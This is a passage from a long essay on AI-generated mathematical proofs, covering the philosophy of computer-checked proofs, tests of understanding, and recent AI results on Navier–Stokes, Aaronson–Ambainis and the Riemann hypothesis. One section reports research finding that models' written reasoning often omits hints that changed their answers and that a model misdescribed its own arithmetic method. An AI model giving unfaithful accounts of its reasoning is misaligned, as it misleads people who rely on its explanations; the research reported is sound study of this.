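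Anthropic published its papers that evening, 30 November. The main result was a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind two new "post-quantum" standards meant to resist quantum computers. For the key sizes in use, it was much slower than existing attacks. None of the papers had anything to do with RSA.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* mentions Anthropic's papers as background. But an attack on the new standards is an odd reason to adopt them faster, so a careful outsider might have suspected that officials knew of a weakness in the older systems. TheZvi reports that this was roughly the case, and that the warnings came from other, unpublished discoveries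 by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Outsiders could also infer something about how serious the discoveries were. US agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, which makes a practical break of RSA unlikely but does not rule out a narrower or slower attack. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common standard based on elliptic curves. Such a change is expensive, so it is better evidence than a post by someone who risks nothing. It is still indirect evidence, because governments had been asking for this transition for years and both companies would have had to make it eventually. A laboratory with an attack on real keys could have proved it by breaking a public challenge key or giving a zero-knowledge proof. But the lack of such a demonstration was only weak evidence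 that no attack existed, since a company worried about attackers might not want to confirm what it could do.

The owner of a computer system could decide whether to upgrade without knowing whether the claims were true. Suppose that upgrading a year early costs a company an extra $1 million, while an attack on its old encryption would cost $50 million. Upgrading early is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing that loss, so a company could reasonably upgrade even if it thought the rumours were probably false. Waiting is also risky because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, and the NSA warned that equipment bought without the new protections might need expensive replacements.

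Mathematicians usually risk more by relying on a theorem with no published proof than by waiting for the proof. Someone who builds on such a theorem gains a few months if it is true, but may have to withdraw the whole paper if it is false. They can still start work without vouching for the theorem by writing "if this theorem holds, then…".

The argument for acting early does not justify every precaution either. A bank that shut down its website on 28 November because of the RSA rumour would have taken a large, certain loss to avoid a very unlikely one. The new systems might also have weaknesses, as Anthropic's own papers suggested. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of more than 20 cryptographers, therefore recommended continuing the transition, but combining systems that are based on different mathematics and that engineers can replace quickly.

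## Is a theorem known if no person can follow its proof?

Philosophers have argued about this question since 1976, when the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. The proof depended on a computer calculation too long for anyone to check by hand, and nobody has found a proof that avoids such a calculation.

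### The four-colour theorem

In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few regions as possible. Like every flat map, it has a region with five or fewer neighbours. Removing that region leaves a smaller map, which needs at most four colours. Kempe then tried to put the region back and give it one of the four.

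Suppose the missing region has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. If no path through only red and blue regions joins the red neighbour to the blue one, we can swap red and blue in every region that such paths reach from the red neighbour. The red neighbour is then blue, so the missing region can be red. If a path does join them, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. We can then swap green and yellow in every region that green and yellow paths reach from the green neighbour. This turns the green neighbour yellow, so the missing region can be green.

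Kempe made two swaps at once for a region with five neighbours. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other. Quanta Magazine (2023) notes that Kempe's flawed proof still contained key ideas of the eventual proof.

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan but replaced the single region with a list of 1,834 larger groups of regions, called configurations. They showed, mostly by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one configuration from the list. A computer then spent more than a month checking that this map could not contain any of them. Together, the two results imply that no map needs five colours.

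Critics worried about the program, but the part done by hand was also very hard to check. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up reading the proof and worked out a simpler one, with 633 configurations. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, with help from Benjamin Werner, finished formalizing this simpler proof in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). Gonthier wrote the checking program inside Coq, proved that it was correct, and had Coq's kernel run it. Readers then had to trust only the kernel, which many other proofs also used, instead of a program written for a single theorem.

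### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof has consequences for mathematics as a whole:

1. A proof has to be surveyable. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, take this to mean that a rational agent can understand it, review it and verify it as a complete whole.
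2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because the computer's part is too long.
3. Mathematicians accept the theorem anyway. They fill the gap with the computer's output and with evidence that carefully written programs are reliable.
4. If the theorem counts as proved, then mathematicians have changed what they mean by "proof", and they know this theorem partly through an experiment.

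Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and a posteriori if it also rests on observation. Mathematics is the standard example of a priori knowledge. Tymoczko accepted the four-colour theorem but thought people could know it only a posteriori.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Other Martians can follow Simon's early proofs, but his later ones are too hard for them, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. For Tymoczko, "by computer" is the same kind of step, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

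Paul Teller replied in 1980 that the first premise is wrong. He argued that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that it can be a proof without being surveyable. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but did not change the concept of proof. Tanswell and Berg add that requiring surveyability would rule out the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, since no individual can take in its thousands of pages.

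Surveyability also combines being able to take in a proof with being able to recognize whether one has reproduced the same proof, and the second can be possible without the first. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) points out that Ludwig Wittgenstein, who discussed surveyability long before Tymoczko, linked it to the second ability. Computers are better than people at recognizing whether two proofs are the same. Volunteers confirmed that two exports of the Riemann hypothesis proof matched byte for byte, although nobody could take in either of them.

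Teller's reply is about what a proof is, so it doesn't refute Tymoczko's claim about knowledge. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that claim in 1980 but denied that it was new, because a long calculation by hand also convinces us only if we believe that somebody did it correctly, which is an empirical matter. Edward Swart, who had worked on the four-colour problem, added that people get tired and computers don't. He proposed the name "agnogram" for a statement that people have checked as well as they can but still can't be sure of. Big Think describes an agnogram as halfway between a conjecture and a theorem.

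### Can a computer preserve a priori knowledge?

In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that relying on a computer does not make knowledge empirical. He began with the example of memory. A mathematician working through a long proof uses a lemma they remember proving that morning. They rely on memory, but the proof contains no premise about how reliable that memory is. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain that the mathematician infers the lemma from the remembered reasoning, not from the fact that they remember it. Otherwise, mathematical papers would need many claims about their authors' memories.

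Burge called this kind of support an entitlement. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains that people can have it without being able to cite reasons for their belief. They lose it if they learn of a reason for doubt, for example that they have been misremembering things all week. A thermometer gives no such entitlement, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning.

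Burge thought that Appel and Haken's computer was more like memory than like a thermometer. It checked each configuration much as its programmers would have, only faster, so they could accept its output unless they had reason to think it had malfunctioned. They had to test the program first, but on this view the tests only showed that the machine could do their reasoning for them, and were not premises of the proof.

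Burge's account, though attractive, applies only when there is no reason for doubt, and Lean's users have had one since the Collatz bug came to light in July 2026. A careful person's confidence in a recent Lean proof therefore rests partly on tests of the software and experience with it, as Tymoczko would have expected. Calling this knowledge empirical matters less than it seems to, because empirical knowledge can be very secure. Most people are more certain that Paris is in France than that they have done a page of long division correctly.

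### Does a theorem need readers?

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked formal proofs for a different reason. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that a proof alone does little to make a theorem credible. By one estimate, mathematicians were publishing 200,000 theorems a year, most of which their colleagues ignored. People come to trust a theorem when they explain it to each other, restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other proofs. Gauss alone found at least six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, and others have brought the total to more than fifty.

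The paper criticized program verification, which means formally proving that software meets its specification. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would ever want to read such a proof, so it could never go through this social process, and people could believe it only "blindly, as a pure act of faith". Most of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a selection the journal printed six months later, were enthusiastic. But the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that its correctness is not a matter for "a general election". W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, which translate programs into machine code that nobody reads.

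The paper's boldest prediction was that a verifier would never report that a real-life program was correct. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) already listed correctness proofs for compilers and for parts of operating systems. One of these compilers, Xavier Leroy's CompCert, later provided a good test of whether such proofs are useful. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. In CompCert, they found mistakes only in parts that the proof did not cover.

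Harvey Abramson, who wrote one of the enthusiastic letters, asked whether anyone could verify the verifier, and suspected nobody ever would. Breitner's kernel con-leche is a verified verifier, with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction.

De Millo and colleagues also expected formal proofs of serious mathematics to be hopelessly long. They cited an estimate of about 2,000 pages for one of Ramanujan's conjectures, even assuming set theory and basic analysis. They were right about the length, as the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem show, but wrong to think it made such proofs impractical. Asperti and colleagues explain that a checker can reuse lemmas it has already checked, so it does not have to expand a proof down to the axioms.

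The prediction that no community would form around formal proofs has mostly proved wrong. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes thousands of researchers who work on formalizing mathematics. They discuss definitions, reuse each other's theorems and improve the shared library, much like the social process that De Millo and colleagues admired. However, this process works best for code that people wrote to share, and few will want to build on Anthropic's repetitive proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

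Two of the paper's claims have held up. People do not read very long formal proofs, and no formal method can show that a specification expresses what somebody wanted. De Millo and colleagues mentioned the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof that the payroll program meets its specification is little use if the specification has a rate wrong. Maurer answered that correctness takes both a formal step and an informal one. This concedes the second claim, and the easy version of Erdős problem 124 shows that the claim applies to mathematics too.

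Commenting later on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport wrote that *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* made excellent observations but came to some wrong conclusions, which seems fair. The paper's main mistake was to assume that people must either read a proof or believe it blindly. They can also examine the proof checker, test it on invalid proofs and compare it with other checkers.

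### Opaque provers and transparent checkers

Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at every stage, but nobody has that knowledge of how an AI model reaches an answer. Duede and Davey argue that this difference affects what people can learn from an AI model. Suppose a neural network has learned to tell which maps can be coloured with four colours, and has never made a mistake in tests. If it reports that every map on an important list can be coloured this way, its record is strong evidence that the report is correct. But nobody can describe its calculation as their own reasoning done faster, so Burge's argument does not apply. Burge contrasted Appel and Haken's computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody understands. Like Tymoczko's Simon, the genius can offer others only a track record.

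A model's opacity doesn't matter if people can check what it produces. In 2023 a system that used a language model to write programs found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in every direction, with no three on a line. The previous record was 496, and people could confirm the new one without understanding the model.

Duede and Davey extend this to formal proofs that are too long to read. A transparent checker goes through the proof as a person would, and at any moment somebody could in principle say which inference it is checking and by which rule. People learn from the checker that a correct proof exists, even though the model and the proof are opaque to them. Duede and Davey conclude that this knowledge is a priori, as Appel and Haken's was.

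Lean's kernel fits this description fairly well, since its code is public and its rules are fixed. So does con-leche, although Claude wrote it. Who wrote a checker matters no more than who wrote a proof, as long as people can read the checker's code and the statement of the theorem about the checker.

When an AI grader judges an AI-written prose proof, by contrast, both the prover and the checker are opaque. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) counts systems that "themselves resist verification" among the main problems with machine-made proofs. Nobody can say which rule such a grader applied at a given step, so its track record is the only basis for trusting its verdict.

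Tanswell and Berg think that even formal checking cannot give AI-written proofs proper mathematical justification. They start from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose somebody has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results for those numbers and gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. No finite list of correct answers can show which rule they are following. People rarely turn out to be following different rules, because they have similar brains and upbringings and constantly compare results. Tanswell and Berg argue that AI models already behave in strange ways, so a model might well use a concept correctly for years and then depart from it.

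Tanswell and Berg do not think checking by people is a reliable remedy. Referees learn to spot the mistakes that human authors make, but a model can go wrong anywhere, including in routine passages that no competent mathematician would get wrong. As the model improves, its mistakes become rarer and readers find it harder to stay alert. If an AI system translates the prose proof into Lean, it might mistranslate the theorem and the proof together, so that Lean accepts a proof of something trivial. They conclude that somebody would still have to read the formal proof.

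This is a strong argument against relying on AI graders, or on translations that nobody has compared with the original theorem. It is much weaker when people have written or read the formal statement, as they have for the Riemann hypothesis. Even if Claude had used a deviant concept somewhere in the 17 million lines, the kernel would have rejected any invalid step.

### Relying on machines and relying on people

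Mathematicians relied on proofs they had not checked long before computers existed. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes a split between those who think mathematicians should never use a result without understanding its entire proof and those who accept a division of labour. Few people could meet the stricter standard. Anyone who used the classification of finite simple groups before this autumn was relying on the work of about 100 authors.

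Many of those authors expected the proof to contain errors but believed it was "fixable", which Tanswell and Berg explain as meaning that experts could easily correct every error without substantial new mathematics. Axiom's formalization mostly confirmed this belief, although the first repair of Walter's mistake needed a new theorem.

In *Trust in Mathematics* (2025), De Toffoli and Tanswell base trust on commitment. A mathematician who claims a proof takes on an obligation to colleagues, who can ask questions and hold the author responsible for mistakes. Katz's questions to Wiles uncovered a gap in his proof this way. A kernel has no obligations, so people can rely on it only as they rely on other tools.

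On the other hand, anyone can run a kernel again, which is much easier than repeating a referee's months of reading. A kernel also checks proofs that no person wants to read. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, quotes Scholze on the study groups that worked through his new theory. As far as he knew, "all of them have stopped short of this proof". He then asked the Lean community to check it.

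Most people who rely on a kernel also rely on other people. Hardly anyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis today has compiled Alpöge's code. The rest believe Sutherland and the volunteers who report having compiled it, and who compared the formal statement with the original hypothesis. This is ordinary testimony, but it is about whether a program accepted a file, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the check with the short version.

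Kempe's readers show that following a proof is not enough for knowledge. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, argues that careful mathematicians can be justified in believing a result even if its proof turns out to be wrong. By that standard, many people in the 1880s had a justified, true belief in the four-colour theorem. But most philosophers would say they did not know it, because their belief rested on Kempe's flawed proof. Someone who relies on Gonthier's formal proof has not followed all of it, but their belief rests on a valid proof and a reliable check. If knowledge required following the entire proof, hardly anyone would know the classification of finite simple groups either. It is more reasonable to say that people can know a theorem without being able to follow its proof.

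### What formal verification leaves open

Formal verification resolves the practical worries of the 1970s about special-purpose programs and tired referees. It still has to rely on a physical machine, but Detlefsen and Luker were right that people who calculate by hand rely on something physical too.

Other objections concern the value of a proof, not whether its conclusion is known. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. They discuss Yehuda Rav's 1999 thought experiment about an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement is true. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because new concepts and methods come from the search for proofs. Kempe's proof supports part of this view, since it was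 wrong but still gave Appel and Haken their plan. But Rav's oracle gives no proofs, whereas a formal proof may contain methods that people can extract later.

The informal step also remains, and it is becoming the bottleneck. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel, 2026) argues that when checking proofs takes almost no effort, the work shifts to deciding whether formal statements mean what they should and whether the results matter. Only qualified people can do this, and their number does not grow with the number of proofs. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that diagnosing a subtle error in an AI-written argument can take years of training, so a society that stops training experts also loses its ability to overrule its machines. Buzzard could not find anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which is an early sign of the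 shortage.

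## What would show that a person or a machine understands a proof?

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the dispute over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof. Mathematicians wanted to understand why four colours are enough, and a month of computer calculation did not help them.

### Thurston, Avigad and explanatory proofs

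In an essay quoted by Collas (2026), Thurston described the main product of mathematics as understanding rather than theorems: "What we are producing is human understanding." He had learned this partly from a mistake. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, in papers that few people could follow. Other mathematicians expected him to finish the subject soon, and most of them left it within a few years. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time teaching people how he thought about them, and that field grew.

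Thurston gave no test for understanding. Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, came closer to giving one in his 2008 chapter *Understanding Proofs*, which treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can fill in details, answer objections, pick out the key step, say where the proof needs an assumption, and give a counterexample when that assumption is missing. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, so on this view understanding comes in degrees.

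Other philosophers have asked what makes a proof explain its theorem. To add up the numbers from 1 to 100, one can write them in a row and then write them backwards underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the sum is half of 100 × 101, or 5,050. A proof by induction shows that the general formula is right for 1 and stays right each time the next number is added. Both proofs are valid, but Marc Lange has argued that induction usually does not explain why a formula holds. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property of the objects in the theorem, and that changing this property leads to related theorems.

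No definition of an explanatory proof has won general agreement, but mathematicians seem to recognize one when they see it. In 2021 Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same statement. The mathematicians agreed very closely on which proofs explained more, though their judgements did not always match what philosophers had claimed.

### Six tests of one short proof

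The familiar proof that √2 is irrational is short enough to try this on. It starts from a² = 2b², with a/b in lowest terms, and concludes that a and b are both even. An examiner could ask a person or an AI system to do the following:

1. State the main idea briefly. If √2 were a fraction, its numerator and denominator would both be even, however often one had already cancelled a 2.
2. Say where the proof uses each assumption. "Lowest terms" matters only at the end, where it turns "both even" into a contradiction. The fact that only even numbers have even squares comes in twice, once for a and once for b.
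3. Predict what fails without an assumption. With 4 in place of 2, the proof has to break, because √4 is 2. It breaks at the step from a² to a, since 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2.
4. Adapt the argument. For √3, "divisible by 3" replaces "even". But √12 needs more thought, because 12 divides 6² and does not divide 6. The proof works again if one follows divisibility by 3 instead of 12.
5. Shorten it. The number a² contains an even number of factors of 2, and 2b² contains an odd number, so they cannot be equal. This version does not need lowest terms at all.
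6. Find a planted error. Suppose the proof says that a² is even and that even numbers have even squares, so a is even. Each of these statements is true, but the reasoning runs backwards. The same reasoning with 4 in place of 2 would "prove" that √4 is irrational.

Anyone who has found the short version of the proof can do most of the other tasks quickly. That version shows that √n is irrational whenever some prime appears an odd number of times in the prime factorization of n, which includes 2, 3 and 12 but not 4. This is roughly the kind of variation Steiner meant.

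These six answers would be weak evidence that an AI model understands the proof, because textbooks contain all of them. A fair test needs a proof newer than the model's training data, and tasks that someone invents after reading that proof. The examiner also has to test more of the abilities separately than with a student. A student who can explain where a proof uses each assumption can usually spot a planted error too, so teachers need to ask only a few questions. Nobody has shown that the same abilities go together in AI models.

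### What the experiments found

AI models have sometimes clearly failed to understand concepts that they could define. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were right. But the models often failed to recognize or produce examples of the concepts they had just defined correctly. One model explained a rhyme scheme and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

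Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested something close to the third task. They took 279 hard competition problems and made two altered versions of each. The original method still worked on one version, but a small change made it fail on the other. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points on the second kind. Some of the wrong answers came from applying the original method where it no longer worked. Models have become much better at competition problems since then, but GPT-5.5 still "proved" some of BrokenArXiv's altered statements, so this weakness has not disappeared.

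Ken Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. Across 14 models, the models failed to correct about 64% of the mistakes in their own answers that they could correct for the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference. The models evidently had the ability to correct these mistakes but did not use it, so a single failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

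A model's written reasoning may not show what it understands. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether such reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

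Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked for its method, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is correct but is not what the researchers had seen it do.

Readers can compare an explanation of a finished proof with the proof itself, whether or not the explanation describes how anyone found it. Human mathematicians also publish polished arguments that leave out their false starts. Stated reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer is a bigger problem when the model gives no proof, because that reasoning is then most of the evidence a reader has.

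### Is ability enough?

Teachers can only judge students' understanding by what the students can do. Students' own feeling that they understand is unreliable. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings fell after people tried to write an explanation. If ability is good enough evidence of understanding in people, it seems unfair to ask more of a machine.

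The best-known objection is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker by following a rulebook. The person understands none of the conversation, and Searle thought the same was true of a computer running a program. Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table of possible conversations.

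A table like Block's could not exist in practice. If an examiner asks 20 questions about a proof and chooses each from 1,000 possibilities, the table needs 10⁶⁰ entries. Any real system that keeps passing fresh tests must therefore work out its answers in some general way, and that is a large part of what people mean by understanding. This does not answer Searle's objection, which is about whether the symbols mean anything to the system, and no exam can settle that.

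These abilities are what matter to someone deciding whether to use a model's explanation of a proof. They would not have satisfied Thurston, who cared about what people understand. A model might pass all six tests on a proof that no human has learned anything from.

### Navier–Stokes: a checked proof that taught little at first

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. They set the acceleration of each bit of fluid equal to the combined effect of pressure, internal friction and any outside force. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. OpenAI's computer-checked proof of 8 September 2026 shows that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

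The official problem allows such a force but requires it to be smooth. Without that requirement the task would be easy, because one could write down almost any flow that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it. That force would normally become infinite too. The difficulty is finding a flow that blows up while the force behind it stays finite and varies smoothly. Even then, a sceptic could say that the force caused the blow-up and that the fluid might never blow up by itself. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced what Understanding AI describes as a stronger solution, which needs no outside force.

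Thousands of AI agents worked on OpenAI's proof for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The resulting paper is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, mathematicians believed it but had learned little from it. James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans", but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

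Two weeks is not long for a paper of that length, and specialists have needed more time for important human proofs. But a human author could have explained the main idea in a talk on the first day. Knowing only that blowup occurs doesn't give mathematicians a new toolkit for complicated flows, including turbulence, but Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations probably would.

### Aaronson–Ambainis: checked, then explained

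The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies noticeably, at least one bit has a sizeable influence.

Both conditions, low degree and values between 0 and 1, are necessary. The sum of n random bits divided by √n has degree 1 and variance 1/4, but each bit's influence is only 1/n. This is possible because the sum's values can exceed 1. A majority vote stays between 0 and 1, but its degree grows with the number of voters. With 101 random votes, changing one vote changes the result about 8% of the time, and with 10,001 votes about 0.8%.

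The conjecture matters for quantum computers because a quantum algorithm that reads its input T times accepts it with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2T. A classical computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until little variation remains. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that for most inputs, the number of bits the classical computer has to read is bounded by a fixed power of T. The bound is far from practical, at about 7 × 10³⁴ bits for 10 quantum reads, an error of at most 0.1 and 90% of inputs. But earlier bounds for general polynomials grew exponentially with the degree, and the theorem rules out an exponential quantum advantage in the number of reads on most inputs.

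David Turturean works at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, whose research system found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model. Lean's kernel accepted the proof. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations repeated the check and that one of the four final theorems relies on a published result that nobody had formalized.

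The company also showed the proof to four specialists before announcing it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) published their own account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, on 10 November, four days after the announcement. The account is good evidence of understanding because it does most of what the six tests require.

Its main idea starts from certificates, in a slightly different sense from the one used for Cole's factors. For a yes-or-no question about some bits, a certificate is a set of bits whose values settle the answer, just as three matching votes settle the decision of a committee of five. A certificate for "yes" and a certificate for "no" must disagree about at least one bit, because otherwise a single input could satisfy both. If small certificates are common on both sides, some bits must appear in these disagreements often, which suggests that they have a large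 influence. The proof needs fractional certificates, which spread weights over many bits, and most of the difficulty is in handling the fact that two of these may overlap very little.

Blanc and colleagues also explain that the proof uses the low degree only to guarantee small fractional certificates. They show why a simpler plan, which uses certificates from only one side, fails. Suppose n voters belong to small tribes, and the answer is "yes" if at least one tribe votes unanimously in favour. That tribe's votes are a short certificate for "yes", yet with tribes of a suitable size no single voter has much influence. This disproves a conjecture by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, who had hoped to use the simpler plan. The example doesn't contradict the new argument, because a "no" requires a very large certificate.

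The specialists also simplified the proof, though with a weaker bound, and derived a new inequality that they consider interesting in its own right. One step still looks mysterious. The proof has to match inputs to each other under certain restrictions, and the obvious ways of repairing a bad matching fail even with three bits. The solution adds up all the possible matchings with plus and minus signs, so that many cancel, and then shows that any remaining matching can be repaired. Blanc and colleagues call this step "magical". They have a short elementary argument for the case without the restrictions but know of no similar one for the full result.

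These readers were unusually well prepared. In August, the same four had proved the conjecture's prediction for quantum algorithms that read their input in a fixed number of rounds. Anthropic's public models also helped them prepare the account, so the explanation was partly a product of AI too. Aaronson has worked on the problem since 2008, but according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof, though he considered it correct.

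### Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody could yet give a comparable account of Alpöge's proof, although several kernels had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began to write one within days, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. Techno-Science reports that it is incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow.

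Claude had meanwhile passed one of the six tests by greatly shortening the proof. Rubinstein announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the 76,000-line version and that the software had found no errors. But the version meant for readers is roughly four times as long. Removing everything the kernel does not use also removes things that help a person, such as intermediate results with a recognizable meaning.

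The other tests would show how much of the proof has been explained. A specialist who understood the proof could say which property of the zeta function makes the argument work, and why it fails for similar functions that have zeros in the wrong places. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found such functions in 1936. These functions have a symmetry much like the zeta function's, but they cannot be written as a product over the primes. Any correct proof must use something that they lack, so a reader could start by looking for the step that uses it in the longer, more readable version.

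### Learning from systems that cannot explain themselves

Chess provides the clearest example of people learning from an opaque system. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal calculations for patterns that affected its choice of moves. They kept those that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kind.

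All four did better on the new positions, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. They had been shown only moves and variations, with no explanation in words, and had to work out the ideas themselves. The experiment was small and had no control group, so practice or easier positions might account for part of the improvement. It still suggests that experts can learn an idea from a system that cannot put it into words.

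In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the knot's geometry. They tested which measurements affected the prediction most, narrowed the list to three, and guessed a formula. The first guess was false, but they corrected it and proved a theorem whose proof does not rely on the network.

In both cases the researchers could change an input and see what happened, or ask the system for more examples, as often as they liked. A Lean archive allows some of this, since a reader can remove an assumption and see which steps fail. Researchers would learn more if they could also question the model that wrote the archive, but outsiders usually can't query an unreleased model.

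### The medallists' declaration and the replies

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accepted that AI systems can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat these problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings.

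According to the declaration, solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until students could learn them from a textbook. A rushed announcement leaves no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The signatories also feared that ideas from AI systems would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop them. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 signatories, compared the difference to that between climbing Everest and being dropped on the summit by helicopter.

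More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, but some prominent mathematicians had not, including Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but rejected the idea that understanding must come first. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, and those for whom it is the reverse. He thinks the subject has benefited from having both, and did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

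In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand. He called understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great challenge and which GPS now does. The comparison works for someone who only needs to use a theorem, but less well for research, because mathematicians often hope to find new ideas in a proof, while a navigator does not need new ideas from a GPS receiver.

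In the second response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepted that understanding is the goal but thought the medallists had criticized the wrong thing. Universities count papers when they hire, and journals compete for results. Doğan found it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He also asked why anyone should assume that AI will become very good at proving theorems but stay bad at the rest.

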